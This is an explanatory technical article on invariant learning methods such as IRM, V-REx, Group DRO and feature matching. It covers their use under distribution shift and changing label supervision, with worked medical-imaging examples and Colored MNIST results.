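# Invariant learning and domain generalisation when the supervision signal changes

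## What can change when a model moves to a new setting?

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that trains models for use in settings they have no training data from. Developers usually train such a model on labelled examples from several other places or periods. Invariant learning methods, which are one approach to the problem, look for a relation between inputs and labels that holds in every training setting, in the hope that it will also hold in a new one. This is least likely when the way labels are assigned differs between settings, because different people assign them or a coding manual has changed.

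Developers might train a classifier to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at a few hospitals, then install it at another. Several different things can change between the training hospitals and the new one.

### Training on several environments

Let X be the film and Y the recorded label. A loss function gives each prediction a number that grows with the size of the error, and a model's risk is its average loss over the whole population. Nobody has data on the whole population, so ordinary training minimises the average loss on the available examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). When the data come from several hospitals, ERM pools the films.

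An environment, or domain, is a setting from which data come, such as a hospital, an annotator or a year. Each environment has its own joint distribution of X and Y. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes environments as the same pair of variables measured under different conditions. Read literally, this means that Y is the same quantity in every environment.

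A known weakness of pooling is that ERM learns any pattern that lowers the average loss, including patterns specific to one place. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* that a pneumonia model could rely on the markers that an imaging device leaves on the film. Such a marker is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training environments through a relation that does not hold elsewhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the best-known invariant method, keeps the environments separate during training to find and discard such features.

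In domain generalisation, a model is trained without any data from the new hospital, while in domain adaptation it can use some. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) treats these data as usually unlabelled. Unlabelled films show how the new hospital's images differ from the old ones but not how its staff assign labels, so they help less with a change in supervision than one might expect.

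*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) notes that a method without data from the new setting must assume some statistical regularity common to the training and test domains, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume. The standard terms for types of shift are largely a list of regularities a method could assume.

### Covariate shift, label shift and posterior drift

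A joint distribution splits in two ways: P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X), and equally P(X,Y) = P(X|Y)P(Y). Each kind of shift moves one of these pieces.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. For example, the new hospital may have older patients, but an X-ray with a given appearance is as likely to be labelled "pneumonia" as before.

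In label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. The new hospital sees more pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on its films. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Label frequencies can differ widely between datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset.

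In posterior drift, also called concept shift or Y|X shift, the distribution of the label given the input, P(Y|X), changes. For example, one hospital might record a chest X-ray as pneumonia while another records the same X-ray as clear. Some definitions also restrict how the inputs can change. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) requires their distribution to stay exactly the same, and *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) requires it to stay almost the same. Here, the term means any change in P(Y|X), regardless of its cause or whether the distribution of inputs also changes. P(Y|X) can only be meaningfully compared for X-rays that could occur in both hospitals.

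Under this broad definition, the kinds of shift overlap. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of films with pneumonia and 10% of films without it. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a film with the shadow has a 47% chance of showing pneumonia. If 30% have it, the chance is 77%. P(Y|X) has changed a lot, even though nothing about the disease or the labelling has. Label shift therefore usually comes with posterior drift. The exception is when the input fully determines the label. In that case, according to the textbook, covariate shift and label shift can both hold.

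Assigning a real event to one of these kinds takes judgement. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) treats a new scanner as a standard example of covariate shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies different imaging equipment as a change in P(X|Y), because the equipment produces a different picture of the same disease. The same paper adds that in healthcare several pieces usually change at once.

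Remedies are specific to the type of shift, so it matters in practice which type has occurred. If only prevalence has changed, lightly recalibrating the model's outputs is often enough. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same recalibration can badly damage calibration when the real cause is covariate shift, and that methods for harmonising images fail when the real cause is a change in prevalence.

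Posterior drift has received less attention than changes in the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to the field's focus on vision and language. It argues that input shifts dominate in computer vision because good human labels are consistent across images, whereas in tabular data missing variables often change the relation between inputs and labels. This argument is reasonable for photographs of cows but much less so for chest X-rays, on which competent readers can disagree.

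### The true target and the recorded label

So far Y has stood for both what the hospital recorded and what the patient had. From here on, Y is only the recorded label, and Z is the true target, in this case whether the patient had pneumonia. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction between an unobserved outcome of interest and its observed proxy, such as medical need and the cost of care, or recidivism and re-arrest.

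For a film X in environment e, the chance of each recorded label is then a sum over the possible true states:

P(Y | X, e) = Σ_z P(Y | z, X, e) · P(z | X, e)

The term P(Y | z, X, e) is the labelling mechanism, which gives the probability of each label given the film and the patient's true state. The term P(z | X, e) describes the world, in this case the proportion of patients with similar-looking films who have pneumonia. Research on noisy labels uses the same decomposition. *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding* (2021) arranges the labelling mechanism for each input as a square table, the transition matrix, with one row per true class and one column per recorded class.

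A change of supervision means that P(Y | z, X, e) differs between environments, whereas a change in the world means that P(z | X, e) differs. Either one can produce posterior drift, and a dataset of films and labels is not enough to tell which one did.

Suppose hospital A labels 40% of films with a particular appearance as pneumonia, and hospital B labels 55%. Both hospitals may label perfectly, in which case 55% of such patients at B really have the disease. Alternatively, the true share could be 40% at both, with B's readers catching every case but also marking a quarter of the healthy patients as ill, which gives 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.55. Both explanations predict the same data, so collecting more films labelled in the same way would not distinguish them.

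The same construction works for every film and any pair of hospitals. We can attribute the whole difference to the world by assuming that Z always equals Y at both hospitals. We can also attribute it all to supervision by assuming that A labels perfectly, that P(z | X) is the same at both hospitals, and that B assigns labels at its observed rates for each film regardless of Z. This last assumption is far-fetched, but ruling it out requires knowledge of how B labels, which is not in the data.

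This obstacle arises in work on label noise even within a single environment. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) states that the transition matrix is in general not identifiable without further assumptions, and *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that many combinations of matrix and true-label distribution fit the same noisy data. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (2022), Liu, Cheng and Zhang found that three independent noisy labels per item, drawn from the same distribution, are both necessary and sufficient to identify the noise mechanism for each item, but most datasets have only one. Guerdan and colleagues make the general point that a model of how the proxy relates to the target cannot be learned from past data, because the data do not include the target.

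Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, define "supervision drift" as a change across contexts in P(Y|X), the distribution of a weak label given the inputs. A weak label is one inferred indirectly from other measurements. They intend the term to describe a change in the supervision mechanism, not a change in the underlying truth alone. But a change in the underlying truth can also change P(Y|X), so the term can obscure which of the two has changed.

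In the reverse case, which is easier to overlook, the relation between image and recorded label stays the same while the relation between image and disease changes. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether a digital edit to the image could have changed the label. An edit could change a label that a radiologist assigned by looking at the film, but not one that came from a laboratory test. Suppose a radiologist labels from the film alone, and pneumonia becomes more common in winter. An ambiguous film is now more likely to belong to a sick patient, but the radiologist labels it as before, so P(Y|X) is unchanged for the recorded label Y. This is covariate shift in the recorded data and label shift for the true target. A model that reproduces the radiologist's labels faithfully in both seasons will miss the rise in risk. Castro and colleagues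 similarly note that a model trained on annotations made from images learns to imitate the annotation process rather than learning the underlying anatomy.

### How supervision changes

Labelling mechanisms differ in a few common ways, and each leaves its own kind of trace.

The simplest change is a different noise rate. For example, one hospital may have senior radiologists label its films while another uses trainees, who make more mistakes. If readers flip the correct label Z with probability η whatever the film X shows, the probability that the recorded label Y is positive is P(Y=1|X) = η + (1 − 2η)·P(Z=1|X). For a film with a 90% chance of pneumonia, raising η from 5% to 20% lowers this probability from 86% to 74%. The more likely label stays the same as long as η is below one half, so this change harms a model's probabilities more than its yes-or-no answers. Real mistakes cluster on hard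 films, but according to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), the most widely used assumption in the field is that noise depends on the true class and not on the particular input.

The threshold or scale used for labelling can also change. One hospital may record pneumonia for any suspicious opacity, and another only for a definite one. Clear films and severe films keep their labels, and only borderline cases are labelled differently. Scores can vary in a similar way. Butler and colleagues mention the Glasgow coma scale, a rating of consciousness on which different observers can give the same patient different scores. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) includes a synthetic test that isolates a shift in numerical labels. The inputs have the same distribution in both domains, but the labels are one unit higher on average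 in the second. Such data would look the same whether an instrument had developed an offset or the measured quantity had actually risen.

Sometimes the definition of the class changes. The move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction, which changed which patients count as septic. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code in the international ICD-10 system until April 2020. Butler and colleagues note that hospitals had until then recorded cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A chest X-ray model trained on codes from early 2020 would have learned a category that later codes split up. If the user now wants to predict the class under its new definition, Z itself has changed and the model faces a different task, but if the user still wants to predict the old class, only the labels have changed.

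Class definitions can differ so much between settings that a class used in one is missing from another. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines patient cohorts in which one cohort's annotation standard cannot record a class that another uses. The paper tested procedures for estimating class frequencies and detecting the mismatch, but they did not uncover this from the data. The correction had to come from the cohort's documentation.

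Finally, a proxy can stop tracking the target even when it is still recorded in the same way. The cost of care may reflect medical need well enough at one hospital. But Guerdan and colleagues observe that enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise their costs while improving their health. At a hospital that enrols many patients, a high cost may therefore no longer indicate great need. Chest X-ray labels have a milder version of this problem. Developers often extract them from radiology reports, which may draw on blood tests as well as the X-ray. If the new hospital orders fewer blood tests, "pneumonia" in its reports carries different information, even though the extraction software is the same.

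Castro and colleagues call changes in labelling policy, grading scale or annotator expertise "annotation shift". Without explicit assumptions about the mechanism behind the change, they see no clear solution other than recalibrating the labels or annotating part of the data again.

The table sets out each change in its pure form.

| Kind of change | What moves | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of films, P(X) | The chance of each label for a given film, P(Y given X) |
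| Label shift | How common each label is, P(Y) | The look of the films within each label, P(X given Y) |
| Posterior drift from a change in the world | The chance of disease for a given film, P(Z given X) | The labelling mechanism, P(Y given Z and X) |
| Supervision: noise rate | How often readers err | P(Z given X), the class definition and the threshold |
| Supervision: threshold or scale | The point at which a finding counts | P(Z given X) and the severity of each case |
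| Supervision: class definition | Which conditions the label covers | P(Z given X), if the user's goal is unchanged |
| Supervision: proxy loses its link | What the proxy reveals about the target | P(Z given X) and the way staff record the proxy |

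## How do invariant learning methods work, and what do they promise?

Invariant learning methods all look for something that stays the same across the training environments, but they disagree about what exactly that should be.

### Invariant causal prediction

The idea was first formalised for tabular data, where each column is a named variable. Suppose that dust exposure causes lung damage, that lung damage causes coughing, and that several clinics record all three. The clinics differ in how dusty the local workplaces are and in how freely doctors prescribe cough medicine. Neither difference affects how much damage a given amount of dust does, so the distribution of damage given exposure is the same at every clinic. The distribution of damage given coughing varies, because a mild cough suggests more damage at a clinic where most patients take cough medicine.

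Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this observation into a search. Write X_S for a chosen set S of input variables. The set is invariant if

P_e(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment e.

The direct causes of Y form such a set as long as the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y. This is because a fixed rule produces Y from its direct causes and random noise. Intervening on a cause changes the rule's inputs, and intervening on an effect changes what happens afterwards, but neither changes the rule. A set that omits a cause can fail, because the missing cause may be more common in some environments than in others.

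The search tests every possible set of variables. For each set, a fast version fits one regression to the pooled data using only those variables, then compares the regression's errors across environments. It rejects the set if the mean or variance of the errors differs by more than chance would explain. The final answer contains only the variables that appear in every remaining set. In the clinic example, the four candidate sets are no variables, exposure, coughing, and both. With enough data, only the set containing exposure alone remains.

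In data from gene-knockout experiments, one gene's activity varied more when other genes had been knocked out than when none had been, which ruled out the empty set of predictors. When Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so they could not rule out the set containing that gene.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every variable this procedure returns is a direct cause. This is because the true set of causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, the intersection of the accepted sets cannot contain anything outside it. The procedure may well miss some direct causes, though. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method returns no variables. The computation also grows quickly, since 20 variables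 already give more than a million sets to test.

When the supervision changes, the important condition is that interventions on Y are not allowed. If Y is a recorded label, switching to a new coding manual or a new team of annotators is an intervention on Y.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Images pose a different problem. No single pixel causes a diagnosis, so there is no sensible list of candidate variables to search. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to learn suitable variables from the data. The model has two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, Φ could be every layer except the last. With R^e for the risk in environment e, the objective is

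minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The objective has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking whether a representation is acceptable requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment and seeing whether a single classifier is best in all of them.

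This amounts to a condition on averages. Take all the examples in environment e for which the representation has some value h. Under squared error, the best single prediction for them is the mean of their labels. The best classifier for e therefore maps h to E^e[Y | Φ(X) = h], and one classifier can be optimal in two environments e and e′ only if

E^e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E^e′[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every h that occurs in both. The same holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. When labels are 0 or 1, the mean is simply the share of positives, so the condition fixes the whole distribution of the label. For a numerical label it fixes only the mean, which makes IRM more permissive than invariant causal prediction.

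An example from the IRM paper, applied to the clinics, shows the difference. Let exposure X₁ have variance σ². Damage is Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and coughing is X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A regression of damage on exposure alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives coughing a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and gives exposure almost none. ERM therefore relies mainly on coughing. At a clinic where σ² = 0.1, the best weights are instead 0.91 for exposure and 0.09 for coughing.

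Exposure is the variable to keep. The search by Peters and colleagues would reject it here because the size of the errors differs between the environments, but IRM accepts it because the mean of Y given X₁ is the same in both. A representation that discards everything would also satisfy the constraint in this example, because average damage is zero in both environments. However, it predicts poorly, so the first line of the objective rules it out.

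IRM seeks a predictor f that minimises the largest risk over all possible environments, max_e R^e(f), including ones absent from training. Arjovsky and colleagues define the possible environments as those in which the mean of Y given its direct causes stays fixed, while the inputs can change in any way and the amount of noise in Y can change to some extent. For linear models, they prove that invariance across enough sufficiently varied training environments extends to all the others, although later theorems describe settings in which IRM fails.

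### The practical version, IRMv1

Solving the two-level problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. An obvious penalty, the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, behaves badly near the right answer. If the representation shrinks coughing almost to zero, the best classifier compensates by giving it a very large weight. The distance drops to zero only when coughing has vanished completely, so training by small steps would have no smooth path to follow.

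They used a gradient instead, meaning the rate at which the risk changes as the classifier changes. They also noticed that the classifier need not be learned, because the representation can absorb any rescaling of it. IRMv1 therefore lets Φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies it by a dummy classifier w, fixed at 1:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w=1.0} R^e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

The penalty measures whether scaling all the predictions in an environment up or down slightly would improve them. If it would, the gradient is not zero and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. At λ = 0 the method is ERM, and a large λ puts invariance ahead of training accuracy.

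With squared error, the gradient is 2·E^e[Φ(X)·(Φ(X) − Y)], so the penalty vanishes when E^e[Φ(X)²] = E^e[Φ(X)·Y]. For the clinics, let the prediction be a times exposure plus b times coughing. The condition becomes

σ²·[(a+b)² + b² − (a+b) − b] + b² = 0.

This must hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, so the bracket and b² must both be zero. That means b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. If a is 1, the predictor gives exposure a weight of 1, which is the right answer. If a is 0, it predicts zero for everyone, which the risk term rules out.

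The penalty does not always select the invariant predictor, because it imposes only one averaged equation per environment, whereas the original condition requires equality at every value of the representation. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, describe another problem with two features and two environments in which four predictors satisfy the IRMv1 equations. Two of these use the spurious feature, and one of the two has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so even perfect optimisation of IRMv1 would select the wrong model.

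### Colored MNIST

The standard demonstration of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from a well-known collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. A classifier that identifies every digit correctly therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment.

They then coloured each image red or green according to the noisy label. Red goes with label 1 and green with label 0 in 80% of images in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but only 10% in the test environment. The table shows what these percentages imply about the label, assuming the two labels are equally common.

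| What the model knows | Chance of label 1, first training environment | Chance of label 1, second training environment | Chance of label 1, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit is 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The image is red | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| The digit is 5 to 9 and the image is red | 92% | 96% | 25% |
| The digit is 5 to 9 and the image is green | 43% | 25% | 96% |

Only the first row is invariant. In the third row, the two training environments differ by four percentage points while the test environment is far from both, so the training data can contain only a slight sign that a relationship is unstable.

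In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the digit only 75%, so ERM learns to rely on colour. Its accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. No rule based on digit and colour can exceed about 85% on the training environments, so ERM must have gained the other two points by memorising individual images. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, while a model trained by ERM on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM therefore recovered most of the benefit of removing colour by hand, without anyone specifying that colour was the unreliable feature.

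The result is weaker evidence of practical performance. The label noise is the same in every environment, the spurious feature is a single colour, and the test environment reverses it almost completely. Scores also depend heavily on settings such as λ. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, acknowledge that some published scores on the task relied on tuning with test data. On a version of the task in the benchmark suite DomainBed, ERM and IRM both scored about 52% when settings were chosen using only data from the training environments.

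### Methods that compare risks

The method that Krueger and colleagues proposed, V-REx, makes no explicit use of a representation. It penalises differences in risk between environments:

minimise Σ_e R^e(f) + β · Var(R^1(f), …, R^m(f)),

where m is the number of training environments and β sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is R^e(f) = R^e′(f) for every pair of environments. The reasoning is that if performance does not change across the training environments, it should also change little when the same kinds of difference become more extreme.

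In Colored MNIST, for example, a model that uses only colour is wrong on 20% of images in the first training environment and 10% in the second, while a model that uses only the digit is wrong on 25% in both. If error rates stand in for the loss, the colour model has a total loss of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while the digit model has a total of 0.50 and no variance. The digit model has the lower V-REx objective when β exceeds 80. V-REx can thus favour a model with higher training error if its error varies less between environments. In the experiment, V-REx scored 71.5% in training and 68.7% at test, much like IRM.

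Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can be enough to recover the causal rule for Y. Their proof assumes that the inputs include all the causes of Y, that the environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that Y is equally hard to predict for every input. The last assumption is demanding. If one hospital's labels are noisier, a good model should have a higher loss there, and V-REx may worsen its predictions elsewhere to equalise the losses. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this and report that V-REx did poorly in simulations with unequal noise, where IRM did well.

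V-REx has the advantage when the mix of inputs also changes. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. They tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. With strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx beat chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three variants.

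Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, also works with the risks but does not try to make them equal. It minimises the worst one:

minimise max_e R^e(f) over the training environments.

Group DRO guarantees that if a new environment is a mixture of the training environments, the model's risk there will be no higher than its worst training risk. This guarantee does not cover the Colored MNIST test, where the link between colour and label is reversed, because no mixture of training environments in which colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time can produce that reversal. Minimising the worst training risk also favours colour over digit shape, since the colour model's worst training error is 20% and the digit model's is 25%. Group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy in training and 22.3% at test.

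### Methods that match features

Another family compares the features themselves and asks for

P_e(Φ(X)) to be the same in every environment e.

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) places CORAL and domain-adversarial training in this family. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, penalises differences across environments in how much the features vary and how they vary together. This is weaker than matching the full distributions, but it takes little compute. Domain-adversarial training uses a second network to predict, from the features alone, which environment an example came from. Developers train the feature layers to make that prediction fail while still predicting the label.

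Both began in domain adaptation, where unlabelled data from the new environment are available. There the promise has the form of a bound, in a version proved by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*:

error in the new environment ≤ error in the old one + distance between the input distributions + disagreement between the labelling rules.

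If we apply the bound to the features, ordinary training shrinks the first term and matching shrinks the second, but neither shrinks the third. The promise is even weaker in domain generalisation, because the developer can only match the training environments to one another and hope that the new environment resembles them.

Matching feature distributions can even make the labels in two environments conflict when a single rule originally fit both. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, inputs in the old environment lie between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. Inputs in the new environment lie between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. A rule that assigns label 1 to inputs between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 to the rest, is correct in both environments. Shifting both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the feature distributions match exactly, but every point with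 label 1 in one environment then has label 0 in the other. Any classifier applied to the shifted inputs therefore has error rates in the two environments that add up to 100%.

Differences in label frequencies also cause trouble. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 30% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them will flag the same share of patients at each. A classifier that is perfect at the first hospital therefore flags 10% of patients at the second and misses at least two thirds of the cases there. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the approach "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. In experiments with three collections of digits, Zhao and colleagues found that domain-adversarial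 training quickly raised accuracy on the new collection, but that accuracy then slowly declined while accuracy on the old one kept rising.

Conditional variants avoid this by comparing features within each label:

P_e(Φ(X) | Y) is the same in every environment e.

This is the label-shift assumption, applied to the representation instead of the raw input. The prediction may still need adjusting for the new hospital's prevalence. Huh and Baidya propose a related method that keeps the average prediction for each label, E_e[f(X) | Y], the same across environments. They present it as the mirror image of IRM, which keeps the average label for each prediction the same.

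The table puts the conditions side by side.

| Method | Condition or objective | What it promises if the condition also holds in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | P_e(Y given X_S) is equal across environments | The selected variables predict the label in the same way there |
| IRM | E_e[Y given Φ(X)] is equal across environments | The same classifier is still the best one for the representation |
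| IRMv1 | The gradient of R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1 is zero in each environment | Scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not improve them |
| V-REx | R^e(f) is equal across environments | The average loss is the same as in training |
| CORAL and domain-adversarial training | P_e(Φ(X)) is equal across environments | The features do not reveal which environment an example came from |
| Conditional feature matching | P_e(Φ(X) given Y) is equal across environments | Examples with the same label have the same mix of features |
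| Group DRO | Minimise the largest R^e(f) | The loss is no higher than the worst training loss, if the new environment is a mixture of the old ones |

Plain feature matching is the only method in the table whose invariance condition does not involve the labels. For every other method, the promise applies to the recorded label, and it extends to the true target only if the two are related in the same way in every domain.

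### When two invariances conflict

On the original Colored MNIST, IRM and conditional feature matching give the same answer. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this is a coincidence of the design, because the digits and labels have the same frequencies in every environment and the digit therefore satisfies both methods' conditions.

Wang and Veitch removed that coincidence in a version with two binary features, shape and colour. They first draw the label, then set the shape to agree with it 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label at a rate that differs between environments. Their change is to vary the label's frequency as well, so that 10% of examples are positive in one environment and 90% in another.

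The distribution of shape given the label is the same in both environments, so shape passes the test of conditional feature matching. It fails IRM's test. Among examples with the positive shape, the share of positive labels is

0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 25%

in the first environment, and by the same calculation 96% in the second. No single classifier based on shape can be optimal in both. Shape also fails plain feature matching, because the positive shape appears on 30% of examples in one environment and 70% in the other.

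When Wang and Veitch trained a model with IRMv1 on four such environments, the model still used colour. For examples with the positive shape, its prediction switched from positive to negative when the colour changed. With the colours reversed at test, those predictions would be right only 42.5% of the time. Wang and Veitch then reweighted the examples so that every environment had the same label frequencies. With this change, the model ignored colour almost completely and reached 75% accuracy, the highest possible from shape alone.

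They also ran the experiment in the other direction, drawing the shape first and letting it determine the label 75% of the time. This fixed the share of positive labels given the shape, while the distribution of shape given the label varied between 25% and 96%. Plain IRMv1 found the right predictor. The reweighted version, which had succeeded before, learned to output zero for every example because the reweighting had destroyed the only stable relation.

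Which condition to impose therefore depends on how the data arose, which the training data do not record. If a disease produces the features on a film, conditional matching is the natural choice, whereas IRM suits a label that the inputs cause. Researchers can also easily make this choice by accident. Wang and Veitch observe that people using IRM routinely rebalance the labels across environments, often without reporting it, and treat this as a harmless aid to training. In their two experiments, that step determined whether the method worked.

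## When should the promise hold if labels keep their meaning?

Invariant learning can still fail even if every hospital assigns labels in the same way, because it also needs suitable features and training environments.

For the promise to hold, some representation must predict the label well and have the same relation to it in every environment, including the new one. The spurious features' relation to the label must also vary across the training environments. If a scanner's marker predicts pneumonia equally well at every training hospital, comparing those hospitals cannot reveal that it is unreliable. There must also be enough environments to rule out misleading combinations of features, and enough examples in each to measure the relations accurately.

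Theorists often combine the requirements on the environments into a single assumption that the environments are "sufficiently diverse". *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) points out that these requirements serve different purposes and can fail independently. It also proves that, when the requirements hold, the label's direct causes are the smallest invariant set of variables. Larger sets that contain all the causes can also be invariant.

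### How many environments a linear model needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, counted the environments that IRM needs under a simple model of the data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with the same probabilities in every environment. The label comes with two groups of features:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I).

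The invariant features z_c have the same averages and noise in every environment, while those of the spurious features z_e vary. The learner sees only a mixture of the two, x = f(z_c, z_e), from which it could in principle recover both. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the method itself.

If f, the representation and the classifier are all linear, then apart from degenerate cases, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only the invariant features if and only if there are more training environments (E) than spurious dimensions (d_e).

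For example, suppose there are two spurious features, brightness and contrast, with equal noise. At hospital A, brightness averages 2 on films with pneumonia and −2 on films without, while contrast averages 1 and −1. At hospital B, these averages are swapped. Each feature alone has a different relation to the label at each hospital, but their sum averages 3 and −3 at both, so it passes IRM's test. The sum also adds information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide, so a predictor that includes it does better on IRM's objective. At a new hospital where both features average −1 on films with pneumonia, the sum averages −2 on those films, which the predictor treats as evidence against pneumonia.

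A third training hospital would normally show that the sum is misleading, and no other combination of the two features would fit all three hospitals. Each environment adds an equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and each spurious feature adds a coefficient that can be adjusted to satisfy it. If there are too few environments and the spurious features are predictive enough, a predictor that uses only those features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant predictor in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious dimensions than a developer has environments.

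### Why a non-linear model can evade the penalty

If f is non-linear, having more environments than spurious dimensions is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRMv1 penalty but behaves like ERM on unfamiliar data.

The construction places a ball around the typical spurious features of each training environment, large enough to hold almost all of its examples. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls and, like ERM, all features outside them. In high dimensions, data cluster at a predictable distance from their average, so very few training examples fall outside the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and balls with a radius about 1.4 times that distance, fewer than four in a million do. The penalty is therefore tiny, and the lower loss on those few examples can outweigh it.

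If the spurious features in a new environment lie far from all the balls, nearly every example falls outside them, and the predictor matches ERM almost everywhere. If the correlation between the spurious features and the label has also reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can reach about 97.5%.

This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Rosenfeld and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, ERM or Group DRO should do as well as IRM. But inputs can overlap without the environments covering that range, which leaves room for IRM to help. In Colored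 MNIST, for example, every environment contains red and green versions of every digit, but only the test environment reverses the link between colour and label.

### When IRMv1 accepts a predictor that IRM rejects

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for the colour, with labels of +1 and −1. With the original disagreement rates, IRMv1's condition leads to the right predictor. They then changed the rates so that the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while the colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% at test.

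The table gives the resulting predictors and their losses, measured as half the squared error. "Linear IRM" restricts the classifier to multiplying the representation by a number. IRMv1 approaches linear IRM as the penalty weight λ grows.

| Predictor | Prediction if digit and colour both indicate +1 | Prediction if only the digit indicates +1 | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test environment |
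|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM relies on colour even more than ERM does, and has a higher test loss. When both bits indicate +1, the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second, so its prediction of 0.96 is too high in both. When only the digit indicates +1, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so its prediction of 0.29 is too low. These errors cancel exactly in each environment, so IRMv1's penalty is zero. Full IRM rejects the predictor because the average labels of 0.95 and 0.93 differ.

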